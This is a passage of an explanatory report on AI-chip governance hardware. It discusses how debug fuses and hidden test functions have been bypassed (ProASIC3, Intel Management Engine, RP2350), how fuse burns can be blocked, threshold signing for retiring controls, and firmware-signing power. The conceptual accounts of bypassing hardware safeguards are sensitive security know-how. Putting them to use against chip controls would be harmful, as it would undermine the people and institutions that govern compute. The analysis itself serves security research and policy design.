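The RP2350's datasheet describes both its debug fuse and the override for it. A dispute in 2012 concerned a route to debug access that another chip's manufacturer had not documented.

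The ProASIC3 is an FPGA from Actel, the company whose antifuses had failed in tests for spacecraft. Unlike the chips in those tests, it stores the customer's design in flash memory. Actel designed it in 2002, launched it in 2005, and was part of Microsemi, another American company, by the time of the dispute. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that the chip had a hidden means of access with its own secret key. The access was built into the silicon, so it did not depend on firmware loaded by the customer. They extracted the key by analysing physical signals from the chip as it ran. According to Evertiq, this took about a day, and the researchers claimed that the function could unlock and reprogram virtually any information on the chip.

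Microsemi agreed that the function existed but disputed the danger. In its reply, which eeNews Europe reported, the company described the function as an internal facility for factory testing and for analysing failed parts, and said it had disabled it in every device it shipped. It said that on a chip a customer had programmed, even Microsemi could not use the function unless the customer supplied their passcode. It could not confirm whether the key extraction worked, because it did not have the researchers' equipment.

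The researchers answered that the passcode was not enough. According to Computerwoche, they argued that customers had to program a special fuse before the function would require both the passcode and the hidden key. They said the company did not tell customers about this fuse, and claimed their technique could recover a passcode within hours.

After a draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012, blogs went well beyond the evidence and took it as proof that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors into American military chips. Skorobogatov treats this as a rumour in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. A more plausible explanation is that the American designers had built in a test facility themselves, and Microsemi's reply supports this. The two sides never publicly settled how well the shipped chips were protected. But they agreed that the chips contained privileged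 access for the manufacturer's use, and customers had known nothing about it.

This precedent is more worrying for the owner of a retired accelerator than Cullen's or Plin's attack. An owner can test the debug port they know about and have a laboratory inspect the retirement fuse, and still miss a factory test function with a separate key. To rule one out, they would need a full list of the chip's test routes and the fuses that close them, preferably with design files that an independent engineer could compare with the finished chip. The open-source guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne prefer would help with that part of the hardware, but the accelerator beside it would probably remain proprietary.

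### Debug access through a firmware flaw

Intel's processors have had a similar problem, though its cause is better understood. The chipsets and system chips that go with them contain a small separate processor, the Management Engine, which runs firmware signed by Intel. In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, of the security company Positive Technologies, found a memory error in that firmware. They used it to run their own code on the Management Engine and then turn on a level of debug access that Intel normally reserves for itself. Intel released corrected firmware that November.

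In 2020 they and a colleague, Dmitry Sklyarov, used this access on a family of Intel's low-power processors to extract the key that encrypts microcode updates. They could then read updates that Intel had kept secret, but they still couldn't sign their own.

Ermolov and Goryachy opened the port through an error in Intel's firmware, which Intel had given the authority to open it. They did not need to change a fuse or make the chip misread one. An accelerator also has management firmware, and if that firmware could reopen a debug port after retirement, any serious bug in it might open the port too. Updates could fix bugs as researchers found them, but the owner would depend on the manufacturer to provide them. A port that no firmware could open would avoid this dependence.

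### What failed in each case

Debug locks have also failed in two cases where the setting was stored in ordinary flash memory, not fuses. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) describes a lock on the GD32F130 microcontroller that is supposed to shut the debug interface down entirely. The researchers reopened the interface by altering the setting on its way from memory to the processor. Texas Instruments (2023) lists an error in some of its MSPM0 microcontrollers that lets a default password turn debugging back on after a customer disables it.

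| What failed | Chip | How the port opened |
|---|---|---|
| The stored bit | None of these chips | – |
| The reading of the bit | RP2350, original version | The chip received a false value in place of its fuse settings |
| The reading of the bit | GD32F130 | The researchers altered the setting as the chip loaded it |
| The logic behind the bit | RP2350, A4 revision | A laser changed a register that overrides the fuse |
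| The logic behind the bit | Texas Instruments MSPM0 | The chip accepted a default password despite the setting |
| The logic behind the bit | Intel chips with the Management Engine | A firmware flaw gave access to the unlocking function |
| A second route | ProASIC3 | The chip had an undocumented test function with its own key |

Some cases could go in more than one row. The ProASIC3 dispute was partly about a fuse that customers hadn't programmed, and Intel's firmware could be called a second route. But nobody restored a burned fuse to its unburned state in any of these cases, which fits the physical evidence that a good burn is very hard to undo. Making the fuse itself stronger would therefore have stopped none of these attacks.

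The problems in these rows also need different remedies. Better circuits can make a false reading harder to cause, and Raspberry Pi had a correction for Cullen's attack in production within about seven months of announcing the attack. Removing an override or a default password is easy if somebody notices it during the design. A second route is the hardest to deal with, because the people checking the fuse may have no reason to suspect that it exists. Muench and colleagues list the dangers of complicated start-up paths among the lessons of the RP2350 contest. A modern accelerator starts many processors and memories in sequence, so it has more places for this kind of mistake than a microcontroller.

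### How much the published breaks can prove

Published attacks don't show how often a fused port stays closed. Researchers choose chips they think they can break, and they are much more likely to publish when they succeed. The RP2350 was an especially attractive target because it had a cash prize, public start-up code and a price low enough that entrants could destroy many chips. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, so we can't calculate a success rate from the four winning entries.

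There may also be many unpublished breaks. Raspberry Pi writes that all chips have vulnerabilities and that most vendors choose not to talk about them. Intelligence agencies and criminals have even less reason to disclose the ones they find.

Open contests are valuable partly because they make some failed attacks public. Nobody won the RP2350 prize in the month when it was $10,000. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that Raspberry Pi's next contest, for an attack on the chip's encryption software, also had no winner after almost six months. The company responded by switching off one of the software's defences and extending the deadline to 31 October 2026. That contest was about recovering an encryption key, so its result is not evidence about debug fuses.

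An AI accelerator would probably get much less public testing than a one-dollar microcontroller. Few independent researchers could afford to grind open a dozen accelerators, and the manufacturer might not publish the start-up code. Several years without a published attack on the accelerator's retirement fuse would therefore be only weak evidence that the fuse was secure.

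## Who could burn the fuse early, block it or refuse it?

Even a fuse that nobody could misread or bypass would need a trigger, and two parties would want to control it for opposite reasons.

The chip's owner decides where the accelerator sits, what power it gets and which messages reach it, and may want the rules to end early. The authority that sets the rules could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states, and may want to keep them in force permanently. It may be thousands of kilometres from the chip, but it has the signing keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents partly through licences that chips can check, calls the licence signing key "the locus of governance authority".

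The flexHEG papers discuss both dangers for rule updates and licences, but not for a retirement fuse. Any conclusion about a fuse is therefore an inference from their proposals for those mechanisms.

### What an early burn would be worth

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt adversaries. A company trying to evade domestic rules would probably act covertly, with a few trusted employees and a few chips that it could report as lost. A state that had openly broken a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, then exploit it on every accelerator it owned.

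Burning the fuse early would suit an openly defiant state better than a company cheating in secret, because inspectors can read a burned fuse and would find evidence in every accelerator the company had altered. Inspectors couldn't check missing chips, however. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that a government could let some of its chips disappear and plausibly deny doing so. They suggest refusing new operating licences to those chips, which would stop them working wherever they were. But this would have no effect on a chip whose fuse someone had already burned, because it would no longer need a licence.

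Someone who stole the update keys could also lift the rules, but a later update might revoke the stolen keys and restore the rules. Nobody could reverse a fuse burn made with stolen keys. The retirement trigger therefore needs stronger protection than the update process, even if using the same keys for both would be convenient.

### Tokens, signatures and several signers

The simplest trigger is a secret token for each chip, like the ones OpenTitan uses. Somebody has to store those tokens for years, and anyone who copies the list can retire every chip on it.

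With a digital signature, the chip needs to store only a public key. An attacker who scans the chip finds no secret, because the private key is kept elsewhere. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses signatures in a different mechanism, in which thousands of small circuits spread across an accelerator each block some essential function unless they regularly receive a signed licence. Petrie would build the public key into the chip's wiring so that nobody could misconfigure it after manufacture, and suggests protecting the private key with specialised secure hardware, strict physical security, and different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would also work for a retirement order.

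With a single private key, one person or office could still retire the chips. For updates, Petrie and Aarne would let the guarantee processor require signatures from k of n parties. In their example code, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the update and checks the signatures one at a time. It skips signatures from anyone not on the list of signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones. A retirement circuit could run the same check on an order that names a particular chip, and turn on the current that burns the fuse when the count reaches k.

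Petrie and Aarne also allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so retirement could require more signatures than other updates. But updates can rewrite the approval rules. Suppose an ordinary update needs three signatures and retirement needs four. Three signers could approve an update that lowers the retirement threshold to three, and then retire the chips. Three signers who wanted the rules to last could instead raise the retirement threshold to five, after which any one of them could block retirement.

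The threshold for retirement and the list of signers would therefore have to be in fixed hardware that no update could change. But then nobody could replace a lost key, remove a state that had broken up, or replace a signature algorithm that someone had broken. Petrie's off-switch deals with forgery by using different algorithms in different circuits, including some that should resist quantum computers. A retirement circuit could require a valid signature under each of two algorithms, so an attacker would have to break both.

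### Five key holders and a threshold of three

The arithmetic of shared control goes back to Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*. Shamir divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. For k = 3, the method draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each person one point on it. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the secret. With two points, every possible secret remains equally likely. (The real calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime.)

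Shamir's method briefly reassembles the whole key in one place, where an attacker might copy it. Separate signatures avoid this but require the same number of people.

Suppose five states, A to E, each hold one key, and retiring the accelerator takes three signatures. Three states would have to collude to retire it early. If A owns the accelerator, A already has one signature and needs two accomplices. A dishonest executive also needs two accomplices in Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques this way. Three states would also have to refuse to block retirement, because if only two refuse, the other three can sign.

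In general, early retirement takes k signers and a veto takes n − k + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking share as n − k votes, which is one too few.) With five keys, the two numbers always add up to six:

| Signatures required | States that must collude to retire early | States that can veto by refusing | Keys that can be lost safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
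| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from three to four means A needs three accomplices, but it also lets two states keep the accelerator governed forever. With a threshold of five, A can't retire it early without everyone's agreement, but any one state can prevent retirement, either out of spite or because it has lost its key.

Even experts can lose keys. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an online election. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part. The association decided to repeat the election with a threshold of two, which would allow two trustees to collude. It could use new keys for the repeat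 election, but a fleet of accelerators with the old public keys built into their wiring could not switch to new ones, and their signers might have to keep their keys safe for ten years or more.

Adding key holders can raise the number of states needed to retire the accelerators early and the number needed to block retirement. With nine keys and a threshold of five, each takes five states. But this only helps if the states act independently, since three close allies among five key holders could retire the accelerators at any time. For rule changes, Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would insist on a veto and that larger groups would take longer to agree. The delay would matter less for retirement, which happens once and is seldom urgent.

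Secret orders would be harder to prevent. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which all the approvers agree to stricter rules, but a few secretly extend the old ones for some of their own data centres. A, B and C could similarly retire a few thousand of their own accelerators without D and E finding out. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs, though they leave the details to future research. If D and E could inspect the sequence, a missing number might reveal a hidden order.

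None of this exists yet for AI chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates a related idea as speculative. It would require several parties to approve a large training run, but it has no prototype, and nobody has settled who the signatories should be, how to manage their keys, or what should happen when one doesn't respond. Ansari also lists the delay that approval adds to every training run. Retirement avoids that delay but not the other difficulties.

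### Blocking the burn

A valid order to burn the fuse fails if the chip can't produce the voltage or current needed. Xbox 360 owners blocked fuse burning this way to stop Microsoft from advancing the console's anti-rollback counter.

According to Free60, the power for burning the fuses came from a voltage regulator on the console's main board, which worked only while its "enable" pin was at a high voltage. A resistor about a millimetre long, labelled R6T3, was part of the circuit that controlled this pin. If an owner removed the resistor or connected the pin to ground, the regulator stayed off and the fuses could not burn, while the rest of the console kept working.

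Microsoft couldn't force a burn on a console without the resistor, but it could keep its software from running on one. After one major system update, these consoles stopped with an error. Fitting another 10,000-ohm resistor usually fixed this, and owners could hold one in place by hand during startup. Some owners of the later slim model reported that it started normally without the equivalent resistor but gave an error when updating.

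Petrie considers a similar attack on AI chips. In one version of the off-switch, each circuit burns an antifuse for every licence it uses, so that nobody can use a licence twice. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses. Petrie notes that burning them depends on an external high-voltage source, which someone might be able to disable. That would stop the count of used licences from advancing and perhaps let the chip's owner keep reusing the same licence.

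In both cases, the owner benefits from blocking the burn. With a retirement fuse, the owner wants the burn and the authority may want to block it. The authority doesn't have the chip, so it would have to act before delivery, by having the board maker leave out a part, or later, through firmware that controls the regulator. An Xbox owner could solder a missing resistor back on, but if an accelerator's missing part were inside the governance enclosure, opening the enclosure to replace it could destroy the accelerator.

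Putting the voltage source on the chip would remove this weak point on the board. A charge pump can raise a chip's ordinary supply voltage by charging capacitors and then connecting them so that their voltages add. Petrie suggests burning the off-switch's antifuses with a charge pump shared between several circuits. Someone would have to edit the chip or interfere with the supply that also runs the chip to physically stop an on-chip pump. The pump matters more for antifuses than for eFuses, which burn at much lower voltages.

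An on-chip pump would still leave three problems:

- Something has to turn the pump on. If firmware does this, whoever signs the firmware can send an update that never turns it on. The retirement circuit would need to control the pump directly.
- If the chip has a fuse that disables further burning, as the Nintendo Switch's processor appears to, anyone who burned it before retirement would remove the exit.
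- The voltage would always be available to an owner trying to retire the chip early, who would then only have to make the control circuit misfire. With an external source, inspectors could keep the supply until the agreed date, although a determined owner could probably substitute a laboratory power supply.

On balance, an on-chip source helps the owner more than the treaty partners. The owner would also want evidence, years in advance, that the burn would work. The chip could include spare fuses and burn one at delivery and another every year. This would show that the voltage source still worked, but not that the retirement fuse was properly connected to it.

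### Refusing to sign

The authority can't do much to stop a retirement order it has already signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that licences and updates can travel by any channel, without an internet connection, and an owner could likewise carry a retirement order into the data centre on a memory stick. The authority's easiest way to prevent retirement is never to sign the order. If retirement requires the authority's consent, the fuse protects the owner only from the authority taking back a release it has already granted.

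Refusing retirement would also be easier than refusing an update. Aarne and Petrie worry that one approver could threaten to reject the next update to extract concessions, because every device would lock down when the current update expired. They would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current update. If a state refused retirement, the accelerators would keep running under the old rules, so that state would face less pressure to give way.

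Three arrangements could avoid the need for new consent when the fuse is due to be burned. Nobody appears to have published a design that uses any of them to retire an AI chip, so their drawbacks are inferences except where a source is named.

#### A trigger held by the owner

The owner could hold the retirement key, perhaps as a token or a switch inside the data centre. The authority then couldn't refuse retirement, but the owner could retire the enclosure at any time, so it couldn't guarantee anything about the chip's future use. The enclosure could still sign truthful reports until it was retired, and the other parties would notice when the reports stopped.

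Whether that would be enough depends on how much a state gains by leaving first. Aarne and Petrie model this for two rivals under an AI treaty. Keeping to the treaty is worth 1 to each side, and winning an uncontrolled race is worth U. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, then staying in the treaty is better when

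U × (1 − p) × w < 1

With their example values, U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, staying is better if w is below about 0.74. If the other side could quickly detect the defection and respond, w might be close to 0.5, and an owner-held trigger would be tolerable. But if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to about 0.56, which leaves very little margin. The answer therefore depends heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure.

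A time lock would make the owner's trigger safer. Petrie and colleagues propose commitments that bind a device to certain rules for a fixed period, during which even its user can't revoke them. The trigger could start working only after such a period ended. This would need a clock that the owner couldn't move forward, whereas Petrie and Aarne's licences need one that the owner can't slow down to delay expiry. The chip could count its operating cycles instead, but then a year spent switched off would keep it governed for a year longer.

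#### A signed order lodged with third parties

The authority could sign the retirement order when the treaty begins and lodge it with third parties, such as neutral states or a court, who would release it on an agreed date or if the treaty collapsed. The authority then couldn't withhold its signature later. When the third parties received the order, they could check the signature against the published public key without using a chip.

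The main drawback is the risk of a leak. Nobody can recall a digital file once someone has copied it, and a leaked order covering the whole fleet could retire every chip at once. Separate orders for each chip would limit the damage if only some leaked, but not if a thief got the whole archive.

It would help to encrypt the order and divide the decryption key among the third parties by Shamir's method. If three of five had to cooperate, two dishonest parties couldn't release the order, and the other three could still release it if two were missing. The arithmetic is the same as for the five states, but the third parties could be people with less to gain from the outcome. Shamir also shows how to issue new pieces without changing the secret, so that a thief who steals one piece this year and another in five years can't combine them. The third parties would have to destroy their old pieces each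 time.

The retirement circuit would also have to accept an old signature. Petrie's off-switch prevents the reuse of old licences by sending out a new random number for each licence and accepting only a reply that includes it, so nobody could sign a reply years in advance. A retirement order could safely leave the number out, because repeating the order to a retired chip changes nothing. The public key that checks the order would have to be fixed in hardware, or the authority could replace it with an update and make the lodged order useless.

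#### Retirement unless consent is renewed

The accelerator could also burn its own retirement fuse unless it regularly received a signed message extending the restrictions. The treaty body would have to keep sending these messages to stay in control. If it fell apart or lost its keys, the accelerators would become unrestricted rather than unusable.

If the rules stay in force only if a message arrives, the owner could escape them by disconnecting the chip from the network. Such a message has the same weakness as a "stop" signal, because the owner benefits if it never arrives. Petrie and colleagues note that an owner can block any stop signal, since the owner controls what reaches the device, and conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it.

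A long lockout would make this escape less attractive. Suppose the accelerator stops working after three months without a message and burns its retirement fuse only after another two years. An owner who blocked the messages would lose two years of use. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. Two years would therefore be a large part of the accelerator's valuable life. A state that needed the chips for less demanding work might still think the wait worthwhile.

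The lockout would also hurt an honest owner if the treaty body collapsed. To reduce this harm, the accelerator could fall back on what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, which always allows some computation, such as work on small clusters. They think this would be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices. It would also mean that an owner who blocked the messages to escape would lose less computation.

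This arrangement reverses the effect of a veto. If renewal requires all five states, any one of them can release every accelerator by refusing to sign. If it requires only three of the five, three have to refuse. Automatic retirement protects the owner if the authority disappears, but an authority with enough signatures can renew its control indefinitely.

A designer could combine these arrangements, for instance by using a lodged order for the normal end of a treaty and a two-year lockout in case the third parties disappeared too. Each extra trigger would make it harder for the authority to keep control forever, but it would also give the owner another way to retire the accelerator early, and an attacker would choose whichever trigger was easiest.

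## What control would remain after the fuse is blown?

If the right parties sign the retirement order, the fuse burns properly, and the chip reads it correctly at every startup, the guarantee processor can no longer block a training job. But the chip and the server around it contain many other small processors, and most of them run firmware that the owner didn't write and can't sign. Somebody might use any of these processors to bring a restriction back.

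Most of these cases depend on who can still change what the chip does by sending it a signed message after the burn. To find out, an engineer would list every public key that the chip accepts, identify who holds the matching private key, and work out what a message signed with it could do. These messages include firmware updates, licences, debug requests and changes of settings. If only the owner's keys are left, retirement has closed the documented routes of outside control, but the list would not include a hidden test function like the one in the ProASIC3.

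The list also has to include messages that the chip waits for. If a chip needs a new licence every week, the licensor can stop it by sending nothing. An owner who looked only for incoming commands would miss this kind of control.

### Where a control could survive

Petrie and Aarne list several existing components that could do the guarantee processor's job if their makers reprogrammed them. They were looking for quick ways to add governance, but these components could also keep governance in place after a retirement fuse is blown.

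Control would most likely remain in the AI chip. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has between 10 and 40 small processor cores for managing the chip. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the host computer and has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. A fuse on the same piece of silicon could easily connect to these cores. If the fuse were in a separate guarantee processor, the AI chip would need a connection to receive the fuse's value. In either case, the fuse would have to control which firmware the cores accept rather than switch them off, because the GPU needs them to run.

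High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the AI chip, poses little risk today because it has little or no reprogrammable computing ability. Samsung and other memory makers are trying to add some. A future stack might run firmware signed by the memory maker, in a part the owner can't replace. A fuse on the AI chip couldn't turn off a function inside the stack unless the memory maker built in a circuit to receive the fuse's signal.

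The network interface controller, or network card, handles traffic between each accelerator and the wider cluster. Modern cards have programmable processors and can read the accelerator's memory directly. A fuse in the enclosure could affect the card only if the card were inside the enclosure or had a circuit that read the fuse. If the card is outside, though, the owner can replace it with one from another company, as Amazon does in some of its Nvidia systems.

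The server management module is similar. It plugs into the server, monitors things like power use, and can usually turn the machine off. If the enclosure covered only a single accelerator, blowing the fuse would not affect this module, but the standard design lets an operator swap the module without replacing the motherboard.

Host software, which runs on the computer that manages the accelerators, is the easiest control to remove. It could record workloads and prove to an auditor what it had run. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner could run other software instead, so software alone can verify how a chip was used but can't enforce a rule. Removing this control wouldn't require a fuse unless the accelerator's firmware didn't work without that particular software.

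Neighbouring machines could provide another control. In one version of flexHEG, each guarantee processor requests permission from an external governance system before it sends data to other accelerators. If the system approves, it supplies their public keys, which the guarantee processor uses to share the key that encrypts its data. An accelerator with a retired guarantee processor would lack the private key needed to take part, so it could still compute but couldn't read anything that governed accelerators sent. Large training runs need thousands of chips working together, so an owner would have to retire a whole cluster, including any governed network switches, to get much use from the release.

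Some proposed controls are spread across the chip. Petrie's proposed embedded off-switch would put up to 10,000 licence-checking circuits on an accelerator, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would occupy about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Each circuit's usage allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Retiring the guarantee processor would not affect these circuits, so the accelerator would still stop once it used up its last licence.

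The off-switch is secure because an attacker has to defeat thousands of separate circuits. If a designer ran a signal from one retirement fuse to all 10,000 circuits to stop their checks, an attacker could use that shared signal to defeat them all at once. Giving each circuit its own retirement fuse would avoid this, but nearly all 10,000 burns would have to work.

When the treaty ended, the regulator could publish its private licence key, which may be a better way to retire this kind of control than blowing a fuse. Every owner could then sign licences for their own chips indefinitely. Publication is as irreversible as blowing a fuse and needs no extra hardware. However, the regulator would have to be willing to publish the key, and doing so would release every chip that accepted it, including stolen ones. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, which would at least let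 a regulator release one batch at a time.

### Adding a licence check to chips already sold

Restricting a chip doesn't require a guarantee processor or an enclosure. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a manufacturer could restrict existing AI chips with a firmware update, a method known as offline licensing.

Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The regulator signs the file. The chip then goes through these steps:

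1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If there is no valid licence, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter, and starts work.
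5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

A chip needs three security features for this kind of licensing: firmware verification, rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has all three. It was unclear how much space the H100 had left for recording used licences. Petrie suggests recording them in spare eFuses. There might be only tens or hundreds of these, so each licence would have to last longer.

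Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. Petrie made these rough guesses without access to the chips' internal designs. But Nvidia did something harder in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Nvidia had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a licence check only has to count cycles.

Other proposals rely on the same ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firmware updates could make chips deactivate themselves if they detect tampering or are moved to an unauthorised place, without a physical redesign. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that slow the chip when they expire instead of shutting it down.

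### The power to install a restriction

Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature protects the key from changes. The regulator decides which chips get licences, but only because the manufacturer has signed firmware containing that regulator's key. The manufacturer could sign another version with a different regulator's key, or with none.

The main weakness of a retirement fuse is that after it ends one function, whoever holds the firmware-signing key can install another that does the same thing.

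Suppose an accelerator's retirement fuse burns in 2035 and permanently disconnects the guarantee processor. In 2036 a government orders the manufacturer to bring the restrictions back. The manufacturer adds a licence check to its next firmware release, raises the version number and signs it. Once the owner installs it, the anti-rollback counter prevents a return to the older version, and the chip needs licences again. The retirement fuse is still burned, so an inspector who read it would wrongly conclude that the chip was no longer restricted.

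The manufacturer could write its firmware to check the retirement fuse and skip the licence check if the fuse is burned, but it could remove the fuse check in a later version. The designers also could not build a circuit that rejects any firmware containing a restriction. A restriction is ordinary code that stops the chip under certain conditions, and a circuit would have no general way to distinguish it from code that stops the chip when it overheats.

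An owner could refuse the update, but Petrie lists several ways to pressure them. A government could require the update by law or make it a condition for buying more chips, and a manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. The chip could also sign a report of its firmware version and rollback counter, so the owner couldn't falsely claim to have installed the update. A company that expected to buy another 50,000 accelerators might well comply, but a state that had already lost access to new ones would have less reason to.

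Blowing the fuse couldn't rule out future restrictions, but it would make them easier to resist. Petrie acknowledges that a licence check in firmware is vulnerable to physical attacks, and hopes that they would be too expensive and unreliable to use on thousands of chips. With the enclosure's sensors and tamper response disarmed, an owner could attempt such attacks without the enclosure destroying the accelerator in response. That advantage might be enough for a state with good hardware laboratories, but it would do little for a small cloud company.

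### Taking the key's power away

To end the manufacturer's control as well, retirement would have to change which firmware the accelerator accepts. It could revoke the manufacturer's key, give the owner a key, or freeze the firmware.

Revoking keys is the most familiar option. A chip may have several slots for public keys, so that if someone steals a private key, the manufacturer can burn a fuse to reject the matching public key and switch to a spare. The H100 brief quoted by Petrie lists key revocation among the chip's features. A retirement fuse could reject all of the manufacturer's keys at once. But the chip then couldn't start if secure boot were still on, and turning off signature checks would let it run an intruder's firmware as readily as the owner's. Revocation is therefore useful only with another way of deciding what the chip may run.

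The chip could instead transfer that decision to the owner, by burning a fingerprint of the owner's public key into an empty slot and then revoking the manufacturer's key. The owner would sign every later update. This would protect against a repair technician, or an intruder with the manufacturer's stolen key, installing restrictive firmware without the owner's consent. It would also let the owner recover from a bad update by signing the older firmware under a higher version number, as manufacturers can on phones.

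Transferring signing authority to the owner wouldn't give them the ability to write the firmware. The code for an AI accelerator is large and proprietary, and few owners could maintain it themselves. They would probably receive a finished file from the manufacturer and sign it without being able to read it, so a security fix could include a hidden restriction. An owner would need the source code, or an independent reviewer who had it, to be confident that an update contained no such restriction.

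Because flexHEG updates can change who approves later ones, a quorum could use a final update to transfer control of the guarantee processor to its owner. But the accelerator's own firmware has a different signer, which may not be a party to the treaty. Several companies make components for each accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne note that a firmware-based restriction would not necessarily need the main designer's help. If a transfer covered only that designer's key, the makers of the network card or memory could still have working keys.

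Freezing the firmware removes the need for anyone's signature. The chip could burn a fingerprint of its final firmware into OTP memory and run only firmware that matches it. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner could then add a restriction through an update, but they also couldn't fix a mistake or adapt the firmware to new drivers and network equipment.

Petrie and Aarne describe the same drawback for a baseline ruleset that nobody can revoke. If researchers found a flaw in it, the authority would need the users' cooperation to patch it. Frozen firmware couldn't be patched even with their cooperation. The chance of a flaw is considerable. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that about a fifth of firmware updates contained at least two or three vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. A frozen chip might be acceptable in an isolated data centre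 whose owner trusted everyone with access, but a cloud company that rents accelerators to strangers would be taking a serious risk.

Transfer to the owner seems the best of these options for most accelerators, provided the manufacturer agrees to keep supplying firmware. It also requires the most preparation, because the empty key slot, the signing tools and the agreement must all exist before the fuse is blown.

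### Boot Guard and Platform Secure Boot

In personal computers and servers, fuses can tie a processor to a particular key. Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot for the firmware that starts a PC, uses fuses in the chipset to hold a fingerprint of the computer maker's public key. At start-up, a small program signed by Intel uses this fingerprint to check a file called the key manifest. The key manifest verifies a second file, the boot policy manifest, which verifies the first block of the maker's firmware.

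In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The leaked files included private Boot Guard keys for 166 products, according to Binarly, a firmware security company. Anyone with the right key could sign altered firmware that an affected computer would accept as genuine. The leak also affected devices from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and other companies.

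The compromised key could not simply be replaced like a stolen password, because its fingerprint was in the fuses. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* quotes an Intel white paper that presents this permanence as a strength, since nobody can alter the policies during the platform's lifetime or disable Boot Guard once a maker has set it up. Binarly warned that revoking such keys could take years or be impossible by design. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Binarly's Matrosov and Pagani (October 2025) wrote that devices were still vulnerable to leaks from years earlier because the fingerprint was fused. By then, the computer maker Clevo had also leaked Boot Guard private keys by leaving them inside a firmware update package.

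A related failure was much easier to repair because the bad key was not in a fuse. UEFI Secure Boot, a later stage of start-up, relies on a "platform key" that computer makers can replace through a firmware update. In 2024 Binarly found that many makers had shipped products with test keys, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and that one of the private keys had been public on GitHub for months. About 10% of the 80,000 firmware files it examined contained test keys. Matrosov and Pagani reported that the company found almost no new cases in 2025.

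AMD's Platform Secure Boot has a similar effect on server processors. When a server maker enables it, the processor burns a fingerprint of the maker's key into its fuses. From then on, the processor starts only with firmware signed under that key. Later owners can still use it with that firmware, but it may not work in another company's server.

This is almost the opposite of retirement, because in both systems the burn ends the owner's freedom to choose who signs the firmware, and neither Intel nor AMD provides a later burn that restores it. A retiring accelerator could use the same technique to bind itself to its owner's key. The designers would have to ensure that only a valid retirement order could fill the empty slot. Otherwise, whoever filled it first could take permanent control of the chip.

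A processor may also accept signed messages through a route that its secure boot key doesn't control. Google researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a US government publication to check microcode signatures across several generations of processors. This allowed outsiders to create microcode updates that the processors accepted. One demonstration made an instruction that should return a random number always return 4. An owner who had taken over such a processor's main firmware key would still have needed to check who could change its microcode.

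### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia has publicly rejected building controls like these into its hardware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement in early August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

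Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Nvidia argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. The main historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 device that encrypted messages but was designed to let the US government read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned the programme. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as monitoring and patching tools, but describes a hardwired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

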